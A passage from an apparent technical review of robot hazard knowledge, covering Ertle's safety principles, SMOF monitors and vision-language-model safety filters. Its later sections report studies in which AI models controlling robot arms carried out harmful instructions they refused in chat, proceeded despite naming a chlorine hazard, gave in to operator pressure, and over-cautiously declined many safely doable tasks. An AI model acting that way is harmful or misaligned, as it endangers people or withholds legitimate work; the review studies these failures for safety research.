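| 7.5 | 0.011 | 0.020 | −0.042 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.010 | −0.204 |
| 12.5 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | −0.538 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | −1.169 |

The formula fits the first two points but is too low at 5 cm. It turns negative a little beyond 6 cm, which makes no sense for a risk. At 10 cm it gives about −0.20, while the table of estimates gives 0.010.

The likely cause is rounding. The thesis prints the coefficient of $d^4$ to one significant figure, as 0.0001. At 10 cm the formula multiplies this coefficient by 10,000, so an error of only 0.00002 shifts the result by 0.2. A coefficient of 0.000122 would also round to 0.0001, and with it the formula gives about 0.016 at 10 cm. Ertle's original curve was therefore probably sound. His experiments used straight lines instead of the curve, so no robot acted on the faulty version.

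A programmer who copied the formula as written would still have a dangerous rule. With the bowl 10 cm from the hot plate, the principle would subtract 0.2 from the total risk, offsetting other hazards. A planner that minimizes total risk would therefore place the bowl just under 15 cm from the plate instead of on the far side of the room. The encoding would be wrong even if the experts, the premise and the attributes were all right. Two simple tests would catch this error: the risk must stay between 0 and 1, and it must never rise as the bowl moves away from the plate.

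Software tools can now prove such properties. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a safety monitor for robots that work alongside people. Rashid writes the monitor's logic in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, so the proofs apply to the same functions that the monitor runs. As in Ertle's design, risk assessment is separate from the choice of action. But the safety thresholds come from a separate configuration, and a proof about the logic would not by itself expose a wrong threshold, so someone has to specify which values are sensible.

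### Adding up the risks

Several principles often apply at once. Ertle's risk assessment server is a program that takes a description of a situation and returns a risk for each principle that matches it. To test it, he simulated a robot carrying a coffee bowl along a fixed path on a small grid, past a power plug, a cooking plate and a hairdryer.

The object list describes the coffee bowl as plastic and as containing hot liquid. It describes the cooking plate as an obstacle and as extremely hot. Two of the server's four principles therefore match when the bowl comes near the plate, one for melting plastic and one for collisions. With $d$ as the distance in grid steps, up to two steps, they are

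$$r_{melt} = 0.8 - 0.4d, \qquad r_{coll} = 0.1 - 0.05d$$

One step from the plate, melting scores 0.4 and collision 0.05, for a total of 0.45. The server's electric shock principle does not match because the plate is not listed as a high-voltage device, and its scalding principle requires a person. Ertle says that the values are not realistic, so the example shows how the server works but provides no evidence about real kitchens.

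He assumes that such risks can be added. The expected harm from two possible accidents is the sum of their separate expected harms, even if one accident makes the other more likely, provided three conditions hold. The severity scale must be proportional, so that an accident rated 0.8 is eight times as bad as one rated 0.1. The harm from two accidents together must equal the sum of their separate harms. And no two principles may count the same harm.

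The last condition is easy to break. A plastic bowl on a hot plate matches both the vapour principle and the fire principle, but burning plastic also gives off vapour, so the sum may count part of the harm twice. The sum can also exceed 1, the top of the scale, which is supposed to stand for the certainty of the worst possible accident. For example, three hazards of 0.4 each add up to 1.2.

Small risks can also add up to a large one. In Ertle's later experiment with a real robot, an obstacle one grid step away has a collision risk of 0.015, and the robot treats a total risk of 0.1 or more as intolerable. Seven chairs, each one step away, would total 0.105. The robot would treat them as intolerable, just like a plastic object one step from a hot plate, which has a risk of 0.125, although most people would worry far more about the plate.

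A designer can avoid some of this by keeping the separate values. The server returns them individually, and another of Ertle's simulators plots them as a risk curve, which shows, for each level of severity, the probability of an accident at least that bad. A likely bump and an unlikely fire remain distinct on the curve. The planner then needs a rule for comparing curves, which are harder to compare than totals.

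### Accepting false alarms

Ertle prefers simple principles that overstate the danger. He notes that a rule based on the physical law for heat radiation between two bodies would need both temperatures, the objects' shapes, the angle between them and their surface properties. Each additional input could be wrong. If a rule needs five independent inputs and each is correct 95% of the time, all five are correct only 77% of the time. With two inputs, the figure is 90%.

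The policy is therefore to accept false alarms to avoid missed hazards. Ertle and colleagues admit that heat and plastic together are not always dangerous, but they regard the principle as "not wrong" within a conservative design. Engineers can add exceptions later. Ertle and colleagues also propose that the first set of principles restrict the robot strongly, starting with rules that always hold, such as never killing a human.

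The policy works well when the robot has an easy alternative, such as an empty counter beside the stove. The robot then loses little by treating a cold stove as hot. But some tasks require the forbidden combination. Many saucepans have plastic handles, so a robot that keeps all plastic away from all heat cannot cook with them.

A false alarm can leave a real hazard in place. Suppose such a pan is smoking on the stove and somebody asks the robot to take it off. Once the robot grasps the pan, it will be holding plastic 0 cm from a heat source, with a risk of 0.184. Under a fixed limit of 0.1, the robot would leave the pan on the stove. A cautious principle is safe only if the knowledge base also contains the risk of doing nothing, here a principle about unattended pans, and the robot compares the two risks.

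### Objects the robot cannot identify

In one of Ertle's simulators, the recognition system gives each object several possible identities, each with a probability. A watering can, for example, is a metal can with 90% probability, a plastic one with 7% and a petrol can with 2%. The remaining 1% is the chance that it is something else. A special principle treats an unidentified object in the gripper as lethal, with both severity and probability set to 1.

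If the robot weights this principle by the missing 1%, it adds a risk of 0.01. In the same simulator, a fully recognised plastic bowl that the robot is carrying towards the stove has a total risk of about 0.005. A tiny doubt about a harmless object can therefore add more risk than a known hazard. Flammable liquid near heat has a severity of 0.7, so the 2% chance that the object is a petrol can adds as much as 0.014 close to the stove. Here the robot is right to take an unlikely identity into account, because a can of petrol beside a hot plate would be a disaster.

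A kitchen after a party might have stacked plates, bowls half hidden under napkins and a few objects new to the recognition system. Under the robot experiment's limit of 0.1, the robot may carry an object only if the unidentified share is below 10%, so it would leave much of the washing-up on the table. Nearly all of these refusals would be false alarms, because very few things on a dinner table are lethal.

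The principle does not help the robot choose a safe place for the object either. The added risk is the same over the counter as over the stove. In the simulator's rule table, the principle covers only what is in the gripper, so the added risk lasts until the robot lets go, wherever that happens. If the unidentified object is in fact a plastic bowl, the plastic-and-heat principle cannot match it. Under these two principles, the risk is therefore the same whether the robot drops the bowl on the stove or puts it on the counter.

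Unidentified objects in the surroundings cause the opposite problem, a missed hazard. Suppose the robot knows that it is holding a plastic bowl but gives the dark glass surface ahead only a 40% chance of being a stove. Weighting the fire risk at contact by that chance lowers it from 0.184 to about 0.074, which is below the limit. No principle in the table covers an unidentified surface, so the robot may put the bowl down. The rule for unidentified objects misses the hazard it was most needed for, despite raising many false alarms about the dishes.

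It would be better for the robot to assume the worst about each unknown attribute than to treat the whole object as lethal. The robot would treat an unidentified surface as hot, and an unidentified object in its gripper as plastic, flammable and full of liquid. It would then keep the object away from stoves, sockets and people, but could still put it on an empty wooden table. Some false alarms would remain, but they would at least steer the robot towards safer places.

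### Risk structures

Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, instead writes hazard knowledge as risk models built from what he calls risk factors. Each factor is a small diagram with three phases: inactive while the danger is absent, active once it has arisen, and mitigated after a countermeasure has reduced it. Events move the factor from one phase to another.

For the stove, the factor would become active when the bowl touches the hot plate. If the robot lifted the bowl away, the factor would move to the mitigated phase, and it would return to inactive once the plastic had cooled. Ertle's plastic-and-heat principle does not take earlier events into account, so it returns zero as soon as the bowl is more than 15 cm from the plate, even if the bowl is soft and still giving off fumes. A designer could add the bowl's recent history to the description of the situation, but the form of the principle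 does not require it.

Gleirscher also gives each factor a range of severity, from the least to the worst expected consequences, while Ertle uses a single value. Gleirscher rates a situation by taking the lowest and highest values across the ranges of all active factors. Two active hazards with the same range therefore get the same rating as one, whereas Ertle's sum would double. Neither method is right in general, because a second hot plate makes a fire more likely, but a second principle about the same plate may not.

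When numbers are unavailable, Gleirscher compares situations phase by phase. One situation is at least as good as another if every factor is at least as far from danger in the first as in the second. This often leaves two situations unranked, for example if one has a fire risk and the other a risk of electric shock. A planner would then need another rule to choose between them, but it would not have to rely on invented numbers.

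The model can also represent how one danger affects the response to another. In one of Gleirscher's examples, a car with failed brakes can no longer brake to respond to a near-collision. A list of separate safety principles would assign a risk to each danger and add the risks, without recording that the brake failure rules out braking as a response to the near-collision. The model can become large, since ten factors with three phases each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, although many of them will never occur. Gleirscher supports the framework with proofs and examples, mostly from road vehicles. He states that it covers only identified risks and cannot establish "absolute safety", a limit it shares with safety principles.

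### Safety rules generated by SMOF

SMOF, a method developed at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, generates the rules for a separate safety monitor. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) bases these rules on a safety margin around each forbidden state. Masson's doctoral thesis, *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019), explains the method and applies it to a robot that checks the lamps along airport runways.

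Engineers begin with an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as "the speed stays below the maximum". The robot's possible states are then catastrophic if they violate the invariant, warning states if they are one step away from a catastrophic state, and safe otherwise. For each warning state, a program searches for an intervention that blocks every path from it to a catastrophic state. In the speed example, the monitor brakes as soon as the speed enters the margin below the maximum. If it waited, the robot might get too close to the maximum for the brakes to work in time.

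The program also checks that the robot remains useful. It tests two conditions:

$$AG\,\neg \text{cata} \qquad\qquad AG\,EF\,s$$

The first property means that no possible course of events reaches a catastrophic state. The second means that the robot can still get to state $s$ from wherever it is, and the program checks this for every non-catastrophic state $s$. Masson calls the second property permissiveness, and it rules out a monitor that keeps the robot safe by never letting it move.

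The runway robot shows why this second check is useful. The robot must not enter certain zones, and the only intervention was a full stop. The program found no rule that met both conditions, because a robot that stops at the edge of a zone cannot drive away again. The engineers had to accept a weaker form of permissiveness, under which a person must move and restart the robot. Ertle's procedure has no comparable test, so its users discover that a principle is too strict only when the robot cannot do its work.

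SMOF's rules are directive, since each links a warning state to an action. Its users check the finished rules for conflicts with one another before installing them. For a small set of rules over a few variables, engineers can find the bad interactions in advance. This also weakens the case against directive rules, which Ertle rejects partly because they can be hazardous for an autonomous system.

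The method also makes engineers consider early whether the robot can observe what a rule depends on. The runway robot carries a light sensor on an arm at its side and has to pass the sensor just above the lamps. Its two original laser scanners could not distinguish a low lamp from a standing person, so a rule that kept people safe would also have kept the robot from measuring the lamps. A third scanner on the arm solved this. For the stove, Ertle's scoring of measurements led the designers instead to save the cost of a heat sensor and accept more false alarms.

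LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists two further applications, a manufacturing robot and a robot that feeds livestock. SMOF has therefore been used more in industry than Ertle's principles, but on narrower problems. In the runway study, the engineers examined 1,623 possible deviations from the planned mission and identified ten serious hazards. The monitor handles four of them: excessive speed, failure to clear the runway, entry into a forbidden zone, and collision. The engineers addressed five others with operating rules for the staff and referred the last to the designers of the robot's body.

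*MakSafe* (2026), a framework for road vehicles, expresses traffic safety rules in a form that a computer can check against branching forecasts of what may happen next. Roads provide lanes, zones and written rules to start from, which a kitchen lacks. An engineer could write a SMOF invariant for the plastic bowl and the stove, with a warning state when the bowl comes within 15 cm of the hotplate. However, a full stop would leave the robot holding the bowl over the heat, so the monitor would also need a way to move the arm back. Each further pair in the hazard matrix could require its own variables and interventions. For thousands of pairs, attribute-based principles are more practical, even though engineers can prove less about them.

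## Hazard knowledge from language and vision models

A pretrained language model can predict that plastic will melt on a hot stove, even though no engineer wrote a rule about it. Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so a robot can prompt one with a camera image and its task to identify what might go wrong. The answer replaces the premise that Ertle's analysts would have worked out from their matrix of object pairs.

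The main advantage of a pretrained model over a matrix of object pairs is coverage. A matrix of 15,000 pairs has no entry for the fondue set that the household buys next week, but a pretrained model can probably name the set's dangers the first time it appears on camera. The robot can also query the model about three objects at once, such as two heaters on one extension lead. However, the designers lose a fixed rule that they can read and test. A neural network's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, so an engineer can only question it and examine its answers.

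### From a warning to a forbidden region

The simplest designs use the model to raise an alarm. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small wheeled robot that works this way. One program writes a caption for each camera image, and another marks the parts of the image that stand out. A language model uses the caption and a summary of the marked areas to classify the scene as "hazardous", "conflict" or "clear". The robot then uses a keyword list to choose a response, such as sounding a siren for a firearm or taking a new route around an obstruction.

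The system was right in 114 of 125 trials (91.2%). On 196 labelled images its accuracy was 82.1%, as it missed 15 of 97 hazards and raised false alarms on 20 of 99 harmless images. The hazards on the robot's route were large printed pictures that filled most of its view, so a real puddle on a grey floor would be a harder test. Answers took between 2.5 and 25 seconds, averaging 6. The robot drove at roughly 0.25 metres per second, so it would cover 1.5 metres before an average answer and about 6 metres before the slowest, which is fast enough to report a spill but too slow to avoid someone stepping out of a doorway.

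Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, connected the model's answers to the motion of a robot arm. They built a safety filter, a component that passes a proposed action if it is safe and otherwise changes it. The robot first makes a 3D map from 50 to 200 images and labels each object. For each one, GPT-4o then answers questions about what the robot is holding. The answers yield three types of constraint:

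- spatial constraints, such as not carrying a cup of water above a laptop;
- behavioural constraints, such as approaching certain objects more slowly;
- pose constraints, such as keeping the cup upright.

For a spatial constraint, the filter fits a smooth shape around the forbidden region and defines a function $h$ that is zero on its surface and positive outside. It then limits how fast $h$ may fall:

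$$\dot h \geq -\alpha(h)$$

In one demonstration, $\alpha(h)$ was $h^2$ normally and $\tfrac14 h^2$ when the arm had to be cautious, so at any given $h$ the cautious arm could approach the region at up to a quarter of the normal maximum rate. The permitted rate goes to zero as $h$ does, so the gripper cannot cross the surface. The filter runs 45 times a second and, from the motions that satisfy every constraint, picks the one closest to the command.

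A person steered the arm through 40 trajectories for each method. With a cup of water near some books, the arm violated a constraint 70% of the time without a filter, 65% with a filter for collisions only, and never with the semantic filter. With the semantic filter, there were no violations in the other scenes either. The arm therefore obeyed the constraints GPT-4o generated, but a hazard that GPT-4o overlooked would not have counted as a violation.

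A separate test compared GPT-4o's constraints with more than 50 written by people. When GPT-4o listed all the constraints at once, it found 78% of them, and only 29% of those it listed were correct. When asked about each pair separately, it found 99%, and 60% of those it listed were correct. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so it may be less accurate on new scenes.

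Both systems convert the scene to text before the language model receives it. If the label is just "bowl", the model has to give the same answer for a plastic bowl and a steel one.

### Recoverable and non-recoverable hazards

In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model the picture itself and the task. The model first determines whether the robot should do the task at all. Putting a metal cup in a microwave is a non-recoverable hazard because it is dangerous however the arm moves. Carrying coffee to a spot beside a laptop is recoverable because the arm can go around the laptop.

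The model cannot answer in free text. It has to choose from a menu of functions and fill in their fields. One function rejects the task. The others each stand for a spatial relation to avoid: above, below, inside, between, or in collision with. Each recoverable hazard becomes a record with four entries,

$$h_i = (a_i, b_i, c_i, r_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the object that the robot moves, $b_i$ the object that anchors the hazard, $c_i$ a description and $r_i$ the relation. The coffee gives (cup, laptop, spill hazard, avoid above). An engineer can log and read such records, which restores part of what a hand-written rule offers. Unlike the conclusion of a safety principle, though, the record contains no risk value, so a stained tablecloth and a house fire take the same form.

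The robot then has to turn the record into a region of space. A segmentation program finds the laptop's pixels, and a depth camera gives their positions in the room. For "avoid above", the software stretches these points upwards into a pillar. It counts the points in each small cube of space and smooths the counts into a density $\rho$. A reference density $\rho_{ref}$, based on the median over the hazard points, marks the surface of the region. Every position $x$ then gets a value

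$$\Gamma(x) = 1 + \frac{\ln(\rho_{ref}/\rho(x))}{\kappa}$$

which is below 1 inside the region, 1 on its surface and above 1 outside. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the field reaches. With $\kappa = 2$, a position with twice the reference density gets 0.65, and one with a tenth of it gets 2.15. The gripper may be clear of the laptop while the cup still hangs over the keyboard, so the software puts a box around the cup, evaluates $\Gamma$ at its corners, face centres and middle, and uses the lowest value. An obstacle avoidance program then bends the arm's path around the region.

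Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared seven models, each with an ordinary prompt and with the menu of functions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Missed hazards, prompt | Missed hazards, functions | False rejections, prompt | False rejections, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 7.5 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 60.3 | 25.6 | 9.3 |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2 | 41.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
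| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The functions helped GPT-4o a great deal, but four of the seven models missed more hazards with them, possibly because some hazards that a model can describe in a sentence do not fit any of the five relations. A combined score that also counts false alarms still rose for five models. The team chose GPT-4o, which cost less than a quarter as much as GPT-6, for the remaining experiments.

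GPT-4o correctly rejected all 96 runs of three dangerous tasks, whatever information it had. Of the 183 runs that the robot could have done safely, it rejected none when given the image and the functions, 127 when given the image alone, and 54 when given a text description and the functions. This is good evidence for giving GPT-4o both the image and the functions, but four of the newer models made no false rejections even with an ordinary prompt.

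In simulation, the robot finished without entering a forbidden region in 81.4% of runs with the method, against 51.7% with plain obstacle avoidance. These averages include three harmless scenes. In the three hazardous scenes, the rates were about 66% and 3%. On a real arm, the method moved the cup safely in all five runs and a dripping raw steak in four of five, while plain obstacle avoidance succeeded once on each task.

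The two categories do not fully cover the plastic bowl example. The model can reject an order to put the bowl on a hot plate, but Ertle's robot had a harmless task, to bring the dishes to the sink, and its own planner chose the stove top. Rejecting that task would be a false alarm, and a forbidden region over the stove would only stop the arm short of its destination. The robot would need a planner that can pick another surface. The field also comes from a single image taken at the start, so it does not move if someone moves the laptop. The five relations cannot express how long the plastic has been on the heat, which Sosa Guzmán and colleagues leave to future work.

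### Stating a hazard and acting on it

A model that can name a hazard when asked may still cause it when it controls the robot. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a low-cost arm. A program sent the model two camera images, the arm's joint positions and the instruction, and the model returned one movement. The program repeated this up to 40 times. The three instructions were to put vitamins in the children's snack bowl, chocolate on the cat's platter and a knife in the toy basket.

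The model attempted the harm in all 15 trials, five per task, and never refused. It completed the harm in four (27%), three times with the vitamins and once with the chocolate. The other 11 attempts failed because the arm was clumsy, so the model would probably have done more harm with a better arm. The model could give up, but it was instructed to do so only when a goal was impossible to achieve, and it never cited the danger as a reason.

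Grover then tested a simple check in which the same model receives the starting images and the instruction before the first movement, and answers whether it would carry the instruction out. The model declined all 15 hazardous instructions, each time naming the harm and who was at risk, and accepted all 15 harmless ones, such as putting the knife on the cutting board. The check would have stopped the arm, but Grover ran it afterwards on recorded images and has not yet tested it in a live run.

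The model reasoned only slightly longer to answer the question from text than before its first movement, using a median of 39 tokens (fragments of words) compared with 35. While acting, it mentioned the harm in its logs in only 3 of 464 calls. It wrote 44 cautious sentences, but 42 concerned the arm's own motion, such as not dragging the blade. This fits Grover's explanation that the control loop prompts the model only to choose the next movement, never to decide whether to proceed. However, Grover did not vary the loop or test whether a safety reminder in the prompt would work as well.

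Three tasks are enough to show that the gap exists, but not how large it is. For 15 successes out of 15, Grover gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 100%. That interval assumes the trials are independent, but five repeats of one task from the same starting pose are nearly the same trial. If each task counts once, the same formula gives 44% to 100% for hazards stopped and 0% to 56% for false alarms. The tasks were also easy to judge, since the danger is clear from the words "knife" and "toy basket" without a picture. An instruction like "Bring the dishes to the sink" gives no hint of danger, and the hot plate may not be in view when the robot answers the question.

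Larger studies find the same gap in other models. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models refused 73% to 84% of harmful requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of the models also controlled a physical arm and refused in 18% of 612 trials. Two of these six, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text but none in their 201 physical trials.

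*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) examined instructions that are harmless in themselves but dangerous because of the scene. In one of the eleven tasks, which is close to the bowl example, the robot is holding a flammable aerosol over a hob it has just switched off, and a person tells it to put the can down in front of it. Six models chose the unsafe action in 6 of 60 answers in the first of two chat versions, and in 28 of 60 when they controlled a simulated arm. Over all tasks, the unsafe share rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator.

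In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the models flagged the hazard before acting. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that mixing bleach and hydrochloric acid gives off chlorine gas, but it still poured, planning to mention the hazard in its final report.

The rise came entirely from the three models with downloadable weights. GPT-6 Astra, which had refused nothing in Grover's trials, had an unsafe rate of 10% or less in every setting. Alt's models could decline by speaking to the operator or stopping, whereas Grover's could only give up on impossible goals. The studies also differed in whether models issued commands such as "pick" and "place" or specified joint positions. Any of these differences might explain the contrast, but neither study tests them separately. A refusal rate therefore describes a model together with its control program.

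Caution kept some models from completing tasks they could have done safely. GPT-6 Astra left 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when it controlled the robot, and both GPT models declined 84% of the episodes in which a safe way to do the job was available. Claude Fable 5.2 found the safe way more often, but it sometimes gave in to pressure from the operator. It followed the hazardous instruction immediately in only 2 of 220 episodes, but did so in 54 more after the operator insisted, usually with no more than a reassurance.

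A model may handle a task badly even when it recognises the risk and chooses to proceed with care. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled the task badly in 27.1% of the cases where it had correctly judged both the risk and the need for constraints. The filters of Brunke and of Sosa Guzmán avoid much of this problem because the model only has to name the hazard, and a separate program keeps the arm away from it.

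### Written rules around the model

In Obi and colleagues' system, a language model proposes the hazards and a fixed procedure decides what to do about them. The model fills in a 12-cell matrix by considering the task alone, then the surroundings, then the person served, and looking each time for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. A second step matches each hazard to a human-written template. The fixed procedure then rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, refers it to a person if no template fits or critical information is missing, and otherwise authorises it.

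Each authorised command comes with a task safety contract, which contains invariants like those in SMOF, guards that must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions that stop the robot. For the bowl, an invariant might require plastic to stay at least 15 cm from any hot plate, a guard might require a cool surface before the gripper opens, and smoke might trigger an abort. Software checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and a monitor checks again before and after each action. After a violation, the monitor blocks all further actions. At the stove, this has the same drawback as a full stop in SMOF.

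On a benchmark of 230 commands, the gate authorised 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. GPT-4o without the added structure also authorised no unsafe commands, but it authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones. Two earlier systems that check commands against constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands.

The gate did worse on ambiguous commands, where the robot should have asked for more information. It asked in only 28.3% of these cases, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone. In another 30 simulated scenarios it authorised nothing, but all 30 were hazardous, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored the same. The trials on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

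*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model before the robot acts, to draft safety requirements that engineers can read. The program picks out the important elements of an instruction and looks up their physical attributes, which Ertle's principles also rely on, in a rule base written by experts. The model then has to describe a hazard that arises from one of these elements or from a combination of two or three. For hot soup and a running child, it described how an emergency stop could itself spill the soup. The resulting requirement limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

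The program generated 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting scenarios. Three human reviewers rated a sample of 108 without being told which method had produced each one. They scored ARGOS 7.26 out of 10 for uncovering rare hazards, compared with 6.43 for the same kind of model without object attributes and 5.29 for a version with step-by-step reasoning but no attributes. The added reasoning evidently did not make up for the missing facts about the objects. The step-by-step version tended to repeat itself, and in one case it described the risk of slipping six times.

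In one example with a rose and a balloon, the model only limited the robot's speed when it had no information about the objects' attributes. ARGOS retrieved the fact that roses have thorns and limited the contact force instead. This is better, but a thorn can pop a balloon with very little force, so a minimum distance would be safer. The ratings measure the quality of the scenarios, not how many real hazards they omit, so Chen and colleagues intend the program to assist human experts rather than replace them.

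### Different answers for the same scene

The most serious objection to hazard knowledge from language models is that, unlike a safety principle, a model can give different answers to the same description. It samples words from a probability distribution, so it may identify a spill hazard on a table in one run and miss it in the next. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence about the next run, and investigators may be unable to reproduce the answer that led to an accident.

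*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites research in which models alternated between refusing and obeying the same harmful request. Results are steadier when the software always selects the most probable words. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used that setting to ask three models the same safety questions three times each about records of software agents, not robots. Each model's three verdicts on a question agreed for 86.6% to 98.8% of the records, depending on the model and the question. At the lowest rate, the verdicts differed for 11 of 82 records.

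Small changes in the input also matter, because a robot never takes exactly the same picture twice. In *SAVeS* (2026), a model correctly went ahead with a safe task, but refused after the researchers drew meaningless circles on the image. Wording seems to matter less, at least in some settings. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tried four versions of a prompt on GPT-5.5, and the model's accuracy varied by 9.1 percentage points on one task and 1.7 on another. For models that output robot movements directly, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that ordinary rewording did little harm, but poor images and altered layouts made behaviour clearly less safe.

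Brunke and colleagues respond by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right 99.1% of the time. But all five answers come from the same model given the same label, so if the model does not associate a spray can with fire, it will probably be wrong all five times.

Engineers can also keep the model itself constant. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard analysis tool that records the exact model version and every call, so that others can replay the analysis. *EMBGuard* (2026) presents small models trained only to spot and explain hazards, which perform about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A manufacturer could install such a model on the robot and leave it unchanged. Both measures make errors easier to trace but do not remove them. *HazardArena* (2026)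 found that a safety layer built on a vision-language model has the same blind spots as that model.

Another response is to accept the uncertainty and bound it. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) combines a model's reasoning about the scene with probabilistic safety guarantees, and reports results close to those of a system given the true context. Such guarantees depend on accurate assumptions about how often the components err.

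The remaining approach is to turn the model's knowledge into explicit rules. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) compiles general safety norms into rules that particular actions trigger and software can verify. The templates of Obi and colleagues serve a similar purpose, as do robot constitutions, which are written lists of rules for a model to follow. The gate's fixed procedure always gives the same decision for the same hazard report, but some variation remains because a language model writes the report.

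Explicit rules again leave out objects that nobody listed. A robot could use both the rules and the model if the model could add restrictions but never lift one that a written rule imposes, even when it classifies a scene as safe. If the model's answers varied, the robot might raise an unnecessary alarm or miss a hazard that no rule covered, but it would still follow the rule that keeps the plastic bowl off the hot plate.

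## Predicting which actions lead to hazards

In the kitchen example, a robot that checks only the present scene finds nothing wrong until its gripper opens over the hot plate, when it is too late to choose another surface. The robot therefore has to apply its hazard knowledge, whether from written principles or a language model, to situations that have not happened yet.

Ertle and colleagues build the action space as a network of situations. They apply every operator whose assumptions hold in the present situation, then repeat this for each resulting situation. The robot checks every situation in the network against the safety principles and adds the risk to its characteristics before the planner looks for a route to the goal.

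The robot can expand the network completely or stop at a fixed depth. Ertle also lets it alternate between predicting and acting, so that the network stays up to date as the room changes. With a fixed depth, a situation at the edge of the network has no recorded successors, so it looks harmless even if the next action would be fatal. To examine a ten-action plan with a lookahead of two, the robot therefore has to expand the network to twelve actions.

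### The safety margin

A plan can avoid every hazardous situation and still pass so close to one that a single wrong decision would be fatal. Ertle and colleagues therefore want the robot to keep its distance from hazards. Distance between symbolic situations is hard to define in metres or seconds, so they measure it in actions. With a safety margin of $n$, the robot computes what could happen if it took $n$ random allowed actions from a given situation.

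The calculation uses a Markov transition matrix $M$, a table of the probabilities of moving from one situation to another in a single action. Each row stands for a starting situation and each column for the next one. If a situation allows three actions, each gets a probability of 1/3, so every row adds up to 1. A situation that the robot cannot leave, such as its own destruction, leads only to itself. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities after two actions, and $M^n$ gives them after $n$. A second matrix $R$ holds the risks, with a row for each safety principle and a column for each situation. The product

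$$RP_n = M^n \times R^T$$

gives the average risk after $n$ random actions from each situation, separately for each principle.

Suppose that situation $S_1$ allows three actions, one of which leads to $S_2$. $S_2$ also allows three, and one of them leads to $S_3$, which is fatal and has a risk of 1. All the other actions lead to a safe situation $A$, where the robot stays. With the situations in the order $A, S_1, S_2, S_3$ and a single safety principle, the calculation is

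$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac23&0&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac23&0&0&\tfrac13\\ 0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad R^T=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad M R^T=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\ \tfrac13\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad M^2 R^T=\begin{pmatrix}0\\ \tfrac19\\ \tfrac13\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

One step before the fatal situation, the risk is 33%. Two steps before it, the risk is zero with a margin of one, but about 11% (1/3 × 1/3) with a margin of two. A robot that looks only one action ahead would treat $S_1$ as risk-free.

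The description in words is the one to implement, because both the 2010 paper and the thesis print $M$ with its rows and columns swapped. The printed version would spread the risk to the situations that follow a hazard instead of those that lead to it.

The formula can also miss hazards that the robot only passes through, a problem that does not appear in Ertle's examples. $M^n$ describes where the robot is after exactly $n$ actions. This is enough for fatal situations, because a robot that enters one is still there later. But if a robot's only route takes a plastic bowl over a hot plate with the next action and away from it with the one after, the hazard appears with a margin of one but not with a margin of two. A designer can fix this by computing the risk for every number of actions from zero to $n$ and keeping the highest value.

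### Testing the equal-probability assumption

Ertle treats all allowed actions as equally likely because this keeps the measure independent of any particular task and because it describes a robot that is exploring, which has to try actions without knowing what they do. The resulting percentages are not real probabilities of an accident.

The risk figure depends partly on how finely someone has divided the robot's abilities into actions. Suppose that a robot in $S_2$ holds the bowl over the hot plate and can lower it, carry it left or carry it right. Only lowering it is dangerous, so the risk with a margin of one is 33%. If the manufacturer adds a fourth action, tilting the camera, which leaves the bowl over the plate, the risk falls to 25%, although the plate is as hot as before and the robot is no less likely to make a mistake. If the manufacturer instead splits "lower the bowl" into a fast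 and a slow version, two actions in four are dangerous and the risk rises to 50%.

Real robots also choose most of their actions deliberately. Suppose a robot picks one action in a hundred at random and otherwise follows a safe plan. One step from the fatal situation, the chance that its next action is fatal is 0.01 × 1/3, or 1 in 300. Two steps away, the chance of making the two bad choices in a row is 0.01² × 1/9, or 1 in 90,000. The extra step therefore reduces the risk by a factor of 300, whereas the figures of 33% and 11% differ only by a factor of three.

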